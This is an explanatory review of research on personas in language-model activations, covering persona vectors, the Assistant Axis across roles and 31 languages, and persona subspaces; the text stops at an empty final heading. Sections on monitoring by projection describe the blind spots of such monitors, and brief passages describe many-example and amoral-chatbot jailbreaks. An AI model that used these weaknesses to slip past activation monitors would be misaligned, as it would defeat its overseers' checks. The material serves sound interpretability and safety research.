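# Personas in the activations of post-trained language models: separate basins or continuous traits?

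## Background: characters, activations and directions

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible token (a word or a piece of a word) is to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A chat assistant usually writes in one recognisable manner, which is helpful, polite and somewhat formal. The same network will write as a pirate if a user asks it to, and it can also slide into another character without being asked. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) gave Qwen 3 32B, a model whose parameters anyone can download, a conversation that moved step by step toward the model's own supposed experience. They then asked it "who are you?" ten times, and it identified itself as a "ghost in the machine" every time.

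Researchers can track changes like this in the numbers a model computes as it produces its next token. To understand their findings, readers need to know where the default character comes from and what these numbers are.

### Many voices, one default

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they train a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text that includes novels, news, code and forum arguments. This produces a base model. The text has many authors, and good predictions depend on who is writing or speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example in which the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story about two former colleagues. Linda wants David to recommend her for a job, but David secretly wants the same job and writes her a lukewarm reference. A plausible ending depends on what Linda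 knows and what David wants, so to predict such endings well, a network must track something about both.

A base model can already serve as a crude assistant without any change to the network. The developer writes the input as a script, with lines for a user and lines for an "Assistant", and the model fills in the Assistant's next line. One early version of this method, which Marks and colleagues describe, put fourteen sample conversations before the user's question, all with a helpful Assistant. The most likely continuation of such a script is another helpful reply.

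In post-training, the second stage, developers adjust the network's parameters until the Assistant's replies are helpful and harmless without any sample conversations in the prompt. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods: further training on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and training against a written specification of how the assistant should behave.

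The default this produces is strongest inside the chat format. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers that set off a user's turn, the model didn't write a poem. It continued the sentence as a line of metadata in a programming notebook, much as a base model might. But the assistant's preferences also affected text outside the assistant's turns. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the *user's* side of a conversation in which the user was flipping a coin. Heads meant a harmless probability exercise, and tails meant writing code to poison a city's water supply. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%, while the base model typically stayed near even odds over many variants of the test.

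### Activations and the residual stream

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers (Llama 3 70B has 80), and the network converts the final list into probabilities for the next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running list the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes a result and adds it back in, so the stream at any layer is the sum of the token's starting list and everything the earlier layers have added. In this report, an activation is the list at one layer for one token. It holds hundreds of numbers in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones.

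Within a layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a multi-layer perceptron transforms the information at a single position. Beckmann and Butlin illustrate this with the phrase "Michael Jordan plays". Attention carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where perceptrons combine the two names and add associated facts such as the sport. Attention then carries those facts to "plays", where the model predicts "basketball". Information about a character could pass from earlier to later tokens in a conversation in the same way.

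An 80-layer model produces 80,000 of these lists in a thousand-token reply, so researchers have to summarise them to measure character. Lu and colleagues mostly use one layer near the middle and average its lists over all the tokens of a reply.

There is little reason to expect any single number in the list, say the 1,734th, to stand for politeness. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would change the individual numbers without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are lines through the space of possible activations and can involve many of the numbers at once.

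### Directions on a flat map

An activation with only two numbers would be a point on a map, with the first number giving the steps east of the origin and the second the steps north. The activation (4, 3) would lie four steps east and three north, five steps from the origin in a straight line. If activations from many replies were plotted this way, and those from flattering replies tended to lie further east than those from blunt ones, east would be a candidate direction for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

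The projection of an activation onto a direction says how far along it the activation lies. Drop a perpendicular from (4, 3) to the east–west line and it lands at 4, so the projection is 4. Cosine similarity compares only where two arrows point and ignores how long they are. Here it is 4 divided by 5, or 0.8. An activation at (8, 6) has twice the projection and the same cosine similarity. For an activation *h* and a direction *v*, with *h · v* standing for the sum of the products of their matching entries:

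projection = (*h · v*) / |*v*|

cosine similarity = (*h · v*) / (|*h*| |*v*|)

Two directions have a cosine of 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point opposite ways. The calculation is the same in thousands of dimensions as in two, but two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A cosine of 0.3, which would be unremarkable in two dimensions, can therefore indicate a real resemblance. Such a space also has room for a great many directions that barely overlap.

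The linear representation hypothesis holds that high-level concepts "are encoded as linear directions" in activation space, as the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) puts it. It is a working assumption with known exceptions. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) describes how a feature may instead occupy a curved surface. A standard example is the days of the week, which models can arrange around a circle that no single line captures. If a trait were represented this way, measuring only its projection onto one direction would give a muddled picture of it.

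The word "direction" is also ambiguous, a problem that *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) tries to resolve. Researchers may use the word for the difference between the average activations of two sets of texts, or for a probe, which is a set of weights that reads a property off an activation. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, but they may not point the same way. The difference describes a shift from one group of activations to the other, while the probe is a way of telling the groups apart. So a direction that detects sycophancy well may not be the best one for producing it.

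Cosine similarity depends on the location of the origin and the relative scale of the axes. The activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, so they look nearly identical, but after subtracting their average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. Stretching one axis tenfold can leave flattering replies on the same side of blunt ones while changing most of the angles and distances. The rotations that Elhage and colleagues describe preserve both angles and distances. Still, a claim that one character lies "far" from another assumes the ordinary geometry of the residual stream, which is not part of the hypothesis itself.

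### Traits, roles and personas

A trait is a single behavioural tendency, such as sycophancy or bluntness. A role is a character the model is told to play, such as a lawyer or a ghost. A persona is a recognisable character with a broadly coherent set of traits and values, whether or not the model was told to play it.

The research papers use "persona" for all three. A "persona vector" usually means a direction for a single trait. Lu and colleagues use the phrase for role directions as well as trait directions, and they also call the assistant the model's "default persona". Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, complain that the word's meaning "stays vague" and define it as whatever persists across documents from one speaker, such as traits, values and style. By their definition, a person who writes stiffly at work and casually to friends has one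 persona, because their values stay the same.

A model can take on a role while keeping the assistant persona. Lu and colleagues found that models told to be a lawyer or a researcher would typically take on the job while still describing themselves as an AI. For this reason, they had to grade replies as "fully" or only "somewhat" role-playing. Beckmann and Butlin give the distinction between roles and personas more weight than most. They reserve "persona" for a stable profile that can be identified again in other contexts, and they hold that a model can role-play Charles Darwin without having a Darwin persona. Their definition requires stability but leaves open how many such personas a model has.

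### Two accounts of the assistant

The simulator view came first. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, credit it to the online writer Janus and apply it mainly to base models. They distinguish the simulator, which is the network together with the procedure that draws one token after another from it, from the simulacra, which are the characters that appear in the text. The simulator has no beliefs or goals, though a simulacrum can appear to have them. The system also doesn't choose a character at the outset and stick to it. They compare it to a performer in improvised theatre, and to a player in a game of twenty questions who never settles on an object. If a user asks a model to think of an object, questions it, has it reveal the answer and then regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier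 answers equally well. They suggest that characters work the same way, because many are compatible with the conversation at any point and each new line rules some out. They offer this as a vocabulary for describing behaviour, and expressly decline to say whether the characters are represented inside the network.

Marks and colleagues apply this idea to post-trained models and do not claim it is original. *The persona selection model* has four parts. First, pre-training teaches the network a distribution over personas, in which some characters are likelier than others. Second, each post-training example serves as evidence about the Assistant, raising the weight of hypotheses that would have predicted the approved reply and lowering the weight of the rest. Third, the result is still a distribution, so chance and the content of a conversation continue to affect which version of the Assistant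 appears. Fourth, one can predict what the system will do by asking what the Assistant would do. For example, one kind of jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training) contains dozens of examples of the Assistant obeying harmful requests. On this theory, the examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant obeys. Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant is one coherent persona across all contexts, or that the theory accounts for everything a model does. They leave open whether the network has any agency of its own behind the character, or is more like an operating system on which the character runs.

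The persona selection model makes a stronger claim than the simulator view, because it predicts that the assistant will share internal representations with characters from the pre-training text. Marks and colleagues cite a good deal of evidence for this, including the work of Lu and colleagues. Jack Lindsey is an author of both papers, so Lu and colleagues' evidence is not wholly independent of the theory. Marks and colleagues also warn of a streetlight effect. Representations carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than ones learned later, in which case researchers would mostly find the kind that supports the theory.

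### A few characters or a smooth range

Both accounts describe a distribution over characters, but neither specifies its shape. The probability could concentrate on a few distinct characters, with little on the blends between them, or it could spread evenly across all the blends.

The first answer is that a model has a few stable characters with boundaries between them, like the cups in an egg box. A marble placed almost anywhere in the box rolls into one of the cups. If nudged, it rolls back, but a hard enough push moves it into the next cup, where it stays. Researchers who hold this view call the cups basins. The assistant would be one basin, and a malicious character might be another.

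On the second answer, traits such as warmth and candour vary continuously, like sliders on a mixing desk that can rest at any height. Some settings are more common because the engineer left the desk that way, but if someone moves a slider a little, it stays where they put it. No boundary separates one sound from another.

Finding a direction for a trait does not show whether personas occupy separate basins or vary continuously, because activations would have a position along that direction in either case. Descriptions of the assistant are also compatible with both views. Minder and colleagues call it an "interpolation of voices" from the pre-training text, which suggests continuous variation, although a blend could also be a stable basin. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training steers models toward one region of the space of characters but "only loosely tethers them to it". That would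 fit either a shallow basin or continuous variation with slight resistance to change. A model might also combine the two, with one basin around the assistant and gradual variation everywhere else.

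## How a direction for evil, sycophancy or hallucination is extracted

Most research on trait directions uses a method that Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Persona Vectors*. They applied it to evil, sycophancy and hallucination (stating invented things as fact) in two small open-weight chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The method takes the difference between a model's activations when it shows a trait and when it doesn't, without any further training. Several groups have since rebuilt the method for other models and traits, and their results show where it is reliable and where it can mislead.

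### From a description to a direction

The researcher first describes the trait in ordinary English. For instance, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as telling people what they want to hear rather than what is true.

A capable language model then turns the description into test materials. In *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), these are five pairs of system prompts (instructions that a chat model receives before the user's first message), forty questions and a scoring guide. Each pair contains one prompt telling the chat model to show the trait and one telling it to suppress it. The researchers use half of the questions to extract the direction and keep the other half to test it.

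The questions must allow both kinds of answer. One question for evil asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet containing a lot of cash. A question for hallucination, given as an example in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026), asks for the main points of Einstein's unpublished paper on telepathy. A model can reply that it knows of no such paper or make up the points.

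The model answers the extraction questions under each prompt, so five eliciting prompts and twenty questions give a hundred replies meant to show the trait. Some won't show it, so a second language model judges the replies. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' version, the judge gives each reply one score from 0 to 100 for whether it expresses the intended character and another for whether it makes sense. The researchers discard replies that score too low on either.

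For each reply that remains, they average the activations at one layer over all the tokens of the reply. They then average these lists within each group and subtract:

*v* = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without the trait)

The result, *v*, is the persona vector for that trait at that layer. Researchers usually compute a vector at several layers and keep the one that changes the model's behaviour most when they add it to the activations. Feng and colleagues tried five layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and chose layer 20. Zeng and colleagues most often got the largest effect at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b, so the best layer has to be found for each model separately.

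Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the evil replies average (3, 1) while the harmless ones average (1, 1). Then *v* is (2, 0). On the map from the previous section, the evil replies are on average two steps further east and no further north. Anything the two groups share, such as being in English or about wallets, cancels out. Dividing *v* by its length gives (1, 0), a direction one unit long. A new reply with the activation (2.5, 4) has a projection of 2.5 onto that direction.

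### How much depends on the set-up

The subtraction removes what the two groups share but keeps every difference between them, including those unrelated to the trait. If the evil replies are also shorter, *v* will partly be a direction for shortness. Varying the prompts and questions averages out accidental differences, but it can't remove differences that always accompany the trait.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured how much the choice of prompts matters in OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. Because they were working with base models, which don't reliably follow system prompts, they described a character called Alex, who either wants to cause suffering or has a strong moral compass, and had the model continue a sentence about Alex finding the wallet. They then repeated the extraction for evil with short stories and with dialogues in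 which Alex speaks next.

The three evil vectors had pairwise cosine similarities below 0.5, so any two were more than 60 degrees apart, though in a space with this many dimensions they are still clearly related. Adding any of the three to the model's activations made its output more evil, but the kinds of evil differed. Sadism, for example, became rare with the dialogue vector.

The choice of judge seems to affect the vector much less than what the model is writing when researchers extract it. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the new vectors had cosines of at least 0.93 with the old ones for all four traits they studied.

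This makes it misleading to talk about *the* evil direction in a model. Zeng and colleagues similarly caution that a vector that works may not be the only or complete representation of its trait. They also acknowledge that they ran no controls with random vectors or shuffled labels, which would have shown how much of an effect comes from merely disturbing the network. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did run such controls.

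Extraction can fail because the model refuses to express the trait. When Zeng and colleagues put the word "evil" in the system prompt of gpt-oss-20b, the model refused, so they had no evil replies to average. They instead used a public variant of the model that someone had fine-tuned to put completing a task ahead of honesty and consent. The variant produced evil replies, and the vector they extracted from it also worked in the original model.

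### Why the subtraction nearly always gives an answer

The formula returns a vector as long as both groups contain replies, and two averages of several thousand numbers are almost never identical. Even if a researcher sorted two hundred replies into two groups by coin toss, the formula would return a short vector, but it would be useless for sorting new replies. Researchers should therefore test a vector on questions they didn't use to extract it. If the vector passes, the two groups really do differ.

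The vector *v* doesn't show what lies between the two averages. If evil is a graded trait, replies can sit anywhere from 1 to 3 on the east–west line, with mildly spiteful ones around 2. But the prompts are written to elicit only the extremes, so the replies gather near 1 and near 3. If evil is instead all-or-nothing, replies can only be near 1 or near 3. The averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1) in both cases, and *v* is (2, 0), so a persona vector for evil is compatible with both separate basins and a continuous trait.

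Filtering makes the problem worse because the average excludes half-hearted replies to evil prompts, which the judge might score at 30. If the model produced many such replies, they would be good evidence for a graded trait.

A fairer test would be to prompt the model for intermediate amounts of the trait and plot where each reply falls along the direction. Replies should fill the gap between the two groups if the trait is graded. If it is all-or-nothing, the gap should stay mostly empty, and a milder prompt should only change how many replies land on each side.

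The spread of trait scores is more informative than the average, because a set of replies that are half at 0 and half at 100 has the same average as a set that are all at 50. When Zeng and colleagues prompted the fine-tuned variant of gpt-oss-20b to be evil, its replies scored 55.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 41. Scores spread evenly between 0 and 100 would have a standard deviation of about 29, and scores of only 0 or 100 with the same average would have one of about 50. So a large share of the replies must have been close to one end or the other. This looks more like separate basins than a continuous trait, but it is weak evidence, because the scores are a judge's ratings of the text, not measurements of activations, and some questions may have been more likely than others to elicit evil answers.

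### Monitoring a model by projection

Researchers can use a persona vector to monitor a model. They average the activations over each new reply, project the average onto the vector and check whether the value rises.

A projection means little without others to compare it with. In the toy example, the evil replies average 3 and the harmless ones average 1, so the new reply's projection of 2.5 is high, three quarters of the way from harmless to evil. Another layer or model would have a different scale.

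A projection also ignores everything at right angles to the vector. The new reply at (2.5, 4) lies three steps north of both groups and about 3 steps from the evil average, which is further than the evil and harmless averages are from each other. It may well be a kind of text that the extraction never covered, such as a court report of a murder, but the monitor would still give a reading of 2.5.

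Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment with Qwen 3 32B on whose trait the monitor has picked up. They used the Assistant Axis, which runs from the average role-playing activation to the default assistant's, rather than a vector for a single trait. They tracked the model's projection onto this axis through a conversation of the kind that turned it into a "ghost in the machine". They then repeated the conversation, holding the model's activations near the assistant's end of the axis only while it wrote its own replies.

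This kept the readings for the model's replies near the assistant's end of the axis, but they drifted away without it. The readings for the *user's* messages were nearly the same in both runs. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model uses the same axis to represent the user while processing the user's message. They call the result preliminary, and it comes from one conversation with one model. If trait vectors behave the same way, a high reading for evil during a user's message might only mean that the user wrote something nasty.

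That is a good reason to take readings only from the model's own replies, as the extraction does. Even then, a high reading could come from a villain's speech in a story the user asked for, so it is a reason to check the reply but far from enough to show that the model has taken on a malicious persona. Low readings also need care, because the evil vectors from descriptions and from stories had a cosine of a little under 0.5. A shift of one unit along the story vector would therefore raise the reading of a monitor built on the description vector by less than half a unit.

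### Whether traits are independent

A monitor for one trait will also respond to another if their directions overlap. Beckmann and Butlin cite two findings that suggest they do. Chen and colleagues found that trait vectors shift together during fine-tuning. In a 2025 study of GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found persona directions that were not orthogonal (not at right angles to each other).

*PERSONA*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, seems to say the opposite. According to its abstract, personality traits appear as "extractable, approximately orthogonal directions". Feng and colleagues extracted ten vectors from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for each end of the "Big Five" dimensions that psychologists use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Opposite ends of a dimension, such as calm and nervous, pointed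 in roughly opposite directions, as they should. Vectors from *different* dimensions ought to be close to 90 degrees apart if the claim is right. Some are a long way from it, by Feng and colleagues' own figures:

| Pair of traits | Cosine similarity | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | 0.751 | 41° |
| Outgoing and careless | 0.635 | 51° |
| Nervous and careless | 0.601 | 53° |
| Calm and careless | −0.714 | 136° |

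These overlaps are very large. Other pairs, including inventive and nervous, are much closer to a right angle, so "approximately orthogonal" fairly describes only part of the set.

Feng and colleagues attribute the overlaps to stereotypes in the training text, where calm people tend to be reliable. The default assistant could be another cause. Before steering, the model's replies scored 96 out of 100 for calm and 94 for dependable, but only 13 for nervous and 3 for careless. Extracting a vector for either calm or dependable therefore means comparing something like the default assistant with a departure from it. The two vectors may overlap because both point towards the assistant.

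Feng and colleagues directly tested independence for only one pair of traits. They pushed the model to be outgoing while varying how compassionate it was, and this variation changed its extraversion score by at most 1.2 points. In a separate test on a pair known to overlap, pushing the model towards nervousness raised its nervousness score from 13 to 97 and its carelessness score from 3 to 18.

They have better evidence that the effects of different vectors add up, which is a separate claim. In their test, one push raised carelessness by 0.7 points, another raised it by 7.7, and the two together raised it by 8.4, the sum of the separate effects. This can hold whatever the angle between the vectors. Adjusting a model's personality may not require independent traits, so long as the side effects are predictable. It is harder to tell which trait has changed, because a rise in carelessness and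 a rise in nervousness will each show up on both monitors.

Overlapping traits could vary together continuously, as height and weight do in people without dividing them into separate kinds. The overlap therefore doesn't show that traits come in distinct packages, as they would if each character occupied its own basin.

### More than one direction for each persona

The subtraction gives exactly one direction, however complicated the trait is. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, Malik and ElSherief (2026) instead look for a subspace, a set of directions that together carry the signal. For example, a plane in three-dimensional space is a two-dimensional subspace.

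Their method starts with the same questions, asked with and without a persona instruction such as "You are a *frustrated* assistant." They train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Its weights, *w*, give one direction that carries information about the persona. They then remove that direction from every activation *h*:

new *h* = *h* − (*h · w* / |*w*|²) *w*

After this step, every activation has a projection of zero onto *w*. The researchers then train a new classifier on what is left, remove its direction as well, and repeat until a classifier does no better than guessing. The removed directions together form the persona subspace. At layer 20, this subspace had 18 to 23 directions in Llama3-8B-Instruct and 26 to 36 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, depending on the persona.

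Those numbers don't mean that frustration has 18 independent parts. In the toy example, removing the difference of means, (1, 0), turns both averages into (0, 1), so they are identical after one round. But a classifier may find another direction that separates the groups, such as (1, 1). Removing that direction leaves averages of (1, −1) and (0, 0), which still differ, so the procedure needs a second round. That round removes the last remaining dimension, and with it all other information about the replies. Malik and ElSherief saw a milder version of this with a persona that uses emoji in Llama3-8B-Instruct. A probe could detect the persona perfectly after the first direction, while later rounds increasingly erased information about the content of the text.

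They also tested how much of each persona was left in Llama3-8B-Instruct after they removed the whole subspace. New linear classifiers identified the persona in held-out examples with 49% to 55% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The difference-of-means vector kept 12% to 25% of its length but was little use for telling the examples apart. Nonlinear classifiers did much better, with 63% to 79% accuracy. So the method removes nearly everything a linear classifier can detect but leaves a good deal of nonlinear information, which a monitor that uses a single projection would miss.

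It is less clear how far this applies to evil or sycophancy. Malik and ElSherief studied six personas: using emoji, writing in capitals, answering in Chinese, answering as an Indian assistant, refusing to answer and being frustrated. They also averaged activations over the *input*, which includes the persona instruction, whereas Chen and colleagues' method averages over the reply. Their classifiers could therefore succeed partly by detecting the word "frustrated" in the prompt, whether or not the model's reply sounded frustrated.

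## Mapping hundreds of roles and locating the default assistant

Lu and colleagues collected activations from hundreds of roles to find out how whole characters lie relative to one another and where the default assistant sits among them. A persona vector can't show this because it is based on the difference between a model's activations with and without a single trait. The study used three open-weight chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

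### From 275 roles to a few hundred points

The researchers drew up a list of 275 roles with the help of Claude Sonnet 4. The list includes jobs such as consultant and debugger, human types such as hermit and fool, and nonhuman roles such as ghost, leviathan and hive. Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. One question asks how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which a diplomatic character and an acerbic one should answer differently.

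The default assistant answered the same 240 questions five times, once with no system prompt and four times with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, then rated how far each answer took on its role. In a "fully" role-playing answer, the model never mentions being an AI. In a "somewhat" role-playing answer, it still identifies as an AI but shows some of the role's attributes. Lu and colleagues dropped the answers that did neither and kept the other two groups separate. If a role had at least ten answers in a group, they averaged the middle-layer activations of those answers to get what they call a role vector. One role can therefore have two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". The 275 roles produced between 377 and 463 vectors, depending on the model, out of a possible 550.

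Each vector is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions and may represent as few as ten answers or more than a thousand.

### Finding the main differences

Four hundred points in thousands of dimensions can't be plotted directly, so Lu and colleagues used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which a set of points differs most. The method first centres the points on the origin by subtracting their average from each one. It then finds the first principal component, which is the line along which the points' projections have the greatest variance (the average squared distance from their mean). The second component is the line at right angles to the first with the most remaining variance, and so on.

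Suppose four roles lie at (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) on a plane. Their variance is 4 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical axis. The first principal component is horizontal and accounts for 80% of the total variance, so a researcher who kept only that component would retain most of the variation among the roles.

In the real models, a handful of components did much of the work. Lu and colleagues call the space they span persona space.

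| Model | Role vectors | Components holding 70% of the variance among roles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 |

These numbers are small next to the thousands of dimensions available, but they depend on choices the researchers made. The 70% cut-off is a convention. Averaging over many answers removes most of the variation between questions before the analysis begins, so individual answers would probably need more components. The numbers also depend on the list of roles, which Lu and colleagues suspect misses some dimensions of character. Beckmann and Butlin call the evidence for a low-dimensional space promising but limited, because it comes from one study of 275 roles in fairly small models. It also isn't clear why Llama needs almost five times as many components as Gemma.

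To test whether activations also vary along the directions of persona space when models aren't told to play a role, Lu and colleagues examined 18,777 assistant replies to prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The components of persona space accounted for between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in the activations for these replies. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the replies' content and syntax. Activations therefore do vary along these directions in ordinary use, but character may not be the cause. For example, a reply containing code and a reply containing a poem could differ along these directions even if the same assistant wrote both.

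### What the components separate

The first component has much the same meaning in all three models. In Llama, the ghost, hermit and bard are at one end, and the tutor, reviewer and consultant are at the other. In Qwen, the wanderer and trickster are at one end, and the evaluator and analyst are at the other. Lu and colleagues computed each role's cosine similarity with the component in each model, then correlated these values between every pair of models. The correlations were all above 0.92, so the roles fall in nearly the same order in all three.

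The models' components are less similar after the first. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective beings, such as a swarm or a hive, to individuals, such as a teenager, and correlates at 0.89 between the two models. Gemma's second component runs from informal roles to systematic ones and correlates with the others at less than 0.61. On the third component, Qwen and Llama correlate at only 0.56, and both are nearly uncorrelated with Gemma. Lu and colleagues named these components by reading the lists of roles at each end, so the labels are approximate.

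### Where the default assistant lies

Lu and colleagues computed the components from the role vectors alone, then projected the default assistant's average activation onto them, so the method did not force the assistant into any particular position.

Of the first ten components, the default assistant is near an extreme only on the first. On a scale from 0 to 1, where the two most extreme roles on a component mark the ends, it was 0.03 from one end on the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end on each of the next nine.

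The generalist is very similar to the default assistant in all three models, and the interpreter and the synthesizer are also often among the closest roles. The least similar roles include the fool, the zealot and the narcissist in Gemma and Llama, and the poet and the pirate in Qwen. The traits most similar to the default also differ somewhat between models. They include calm and methodical in Gemma, pensive and educational in Qwen, and patient and diplomatic in Llama.

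The first component may be prominent partly because the analysis included both "fully" and "somewhat" vectors, which differ in whether the model still calls itself an AI. Running the analysis on the "fully" vectors alone would test this.

The pattern did not hold in Llama 3.1 70B, which Lu and colleagues used for some additional tests. In that model, the first component did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the rest, and the default assistant did not lie at either end.

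### The Assistant Axis

Because of exceptions like this, Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis without using principal components. It is a difference of means, like a persona vector:

Assistant Axis = (mean default activation) − (mean of the "fully" role-playing vectors)

Researchers can compute this direction at any layer. An activation with a high projection onto it resembles the default assistant's in this respect, and one with a low projection resembles the average role-player's.

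In the three main models, the axis and the first component had a cosine similarity above 0.60 at every layer and above 0.71 at the middle layer. A cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, which is a very close match in a space with this many dimensions. But the two are not interchangeable, because at that cosine only about half of the axis's squared length lies along the first component (0.71² ≈ 0.5). The other half may include anything that separates the default assistant from role-players in general but doesn't separate role-players from one another. For example, all of the role-playing answers and none of the default ones follow an instruction to be someone.

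Defining the direction as a difference of means guarantees that the default assistant scores higher than the average role in any model. The evidence that the assistant is an extreme character therefore has to come from the first component, where the result could have been different.

A projection onto the axis also leaves out differences in other directions. In Qwen 3 32B, for example, the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant along the axis.

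### A second map, made from traits

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis in the same three models with 240 traits instead of roles. They used Chen and colleagues' method to extract a vector for each trait, generating 2,400 answers per trait and keeping only answer pairs whose scores differed by at least 50 points on a 100-point scale.

This map has even fewer main dimensions. Four components explain 70% of the variance in Gemma and in Qwen, and seven do in Llama. It is also more consistent across models, with correlations of at least 0.70 on each of the first three components. The first component runs from traits such as conscientious, methodical and calm to traits such as flippant, mercurial and bitter. Lu and colleagues think this component again reflects the assistant, since developers train for the first kind of trait and discourage the second.

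A dominant axis like this may explain why Feng and colleagues' vectors for "calm" and "dependable" overlapped so much, since both would point towards the assistant.

The second map is only partly independent of the first, because it comes from the same models and much the same procedure. It also provides little evidence about whether traits come in degrees, because the 50-point rule removes comparisons between mild and moderate cases.

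### The axis in 31 languages

Lu and colleagues worked in English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted a separate Assistant Axis in each of 31 languages, mainly in Qwen 3 32B. They sampled 30 roles and 50 questions from Lu and colleagues' lists and translated them with GPT-5.6 Sol. The smaller sample was large enough for English, where the resulting axis had a cosine of 0.964 with the published one, close to the 0.969 between two independent English runs.

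The axes matched much less closely across languages than between the two English runs, which were 14 degrees apart. Cosines with the English axis averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish (about 24 degrees) to 0.378 for Swahili (about 68 degrees).

Random noise can't account for a gap of that size. When Yoo and colleagues repeated the Swahili extraction, the axes from the two runs had a cosine of 0.886. If English and Swahili shared one axis, the noise seen in these runs would lower the cosine between them only to about 0.93.

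The axes are still related, since even 0.378 is far above chance. Yoo and colleagues also used the Jacobian lens, which finds the words that a direction makes a model more likely to produce. In 26 of the 31 languages, the top-ranked word for the axis was "recommendations" or "policies".

A language's axis tends to match the English one more closely when more text exists in that language. Yoo and colleagues estimated the amount of text from each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Languages with more than 1% of the pages had an average cosine of 0.846 with the English axis, and those with less than 0.1% averaged 0.577. Across all languages, the rank correlation between share and cosine was 0.774, where 1 would mean an identical order. The axis was also longer in languages with more text, so the default assistant and the average role-player are further apart in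 those languages.

Some obvious alternative explanations fail. The judge accepted 82% of answers as full role-play in high-resource languages but only 38% in low-resource ones, which could have distorted the comparison. But Yoo and colleagues recomputed every axis without the judge and got almost the same correlations. Vocabulary similarity to English didn't explain the pattern either. Models split text in rarer languages into more and smaller tokens, which accounted for only part of the difference in cosines.

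Translation quality is a bigger worry, because no native speakers checked the prompts. If GPT-5.6 Sol translates worse into languages with less text, the poorer prompts could produce part of the pattern. Two other models also show the trend, with a rank correlation of 0.834 in Gemma 2 27B but only 0.482 in Llama 3.3 70B.

Chinese is an exception to the rule, because it has plenty of text online but its axis has a cosine of only 0.621 with the English axis. Its cosine with the other 29 non-English axes averages 0.509, while those axes average 0.785 with one another. The Chinese axis is also the longest of the 31. The Chinese company Alibaba developed Qwen, so the model has probably seen more Chinese than you would expect from Common Crawl. That might explain the axis's length but not its unusual direction. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese-speaking assistant has an extra component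 of rule-following, since other researchers have found that Qwen 3 models refuse or answer falsely on politically sensitive topics in Chinese. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by extracting the Chinese axis from models developed outside China.

The differences matter for anyone who uses the axis as a monitor. Lu and colleagues had set a minimum reading for Qwen, based on English answers, as part of a method for keeping the model near the assistant. Yoo and colleagues compared default answers in 31 languages with that minimum, and only English was above it. A monitor with the English threshold would therefore flag the default assistant as having drifted just because it answered in German.

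Yoo and colleagues take the low readings in low-resource languages to mean that the default assistant is already closer to role-playing in those languages. The shorter axes in those languages give this some support, as does a small test with a jailbreak that asks the model to play an amoral chatbot. In that test, the model's harmful replies were closer to its default in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, but the comparison covered only two or three languages in each group.

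The language itself might also shift the projection. If writing in Swahili lowered the projection of default and role-playing answers equally, the default's projection would fall without the model being any closer to playing a role. A fairer comparison would be between each language's default answers and role-playing answers in that language.

### What else a low reading may reflect

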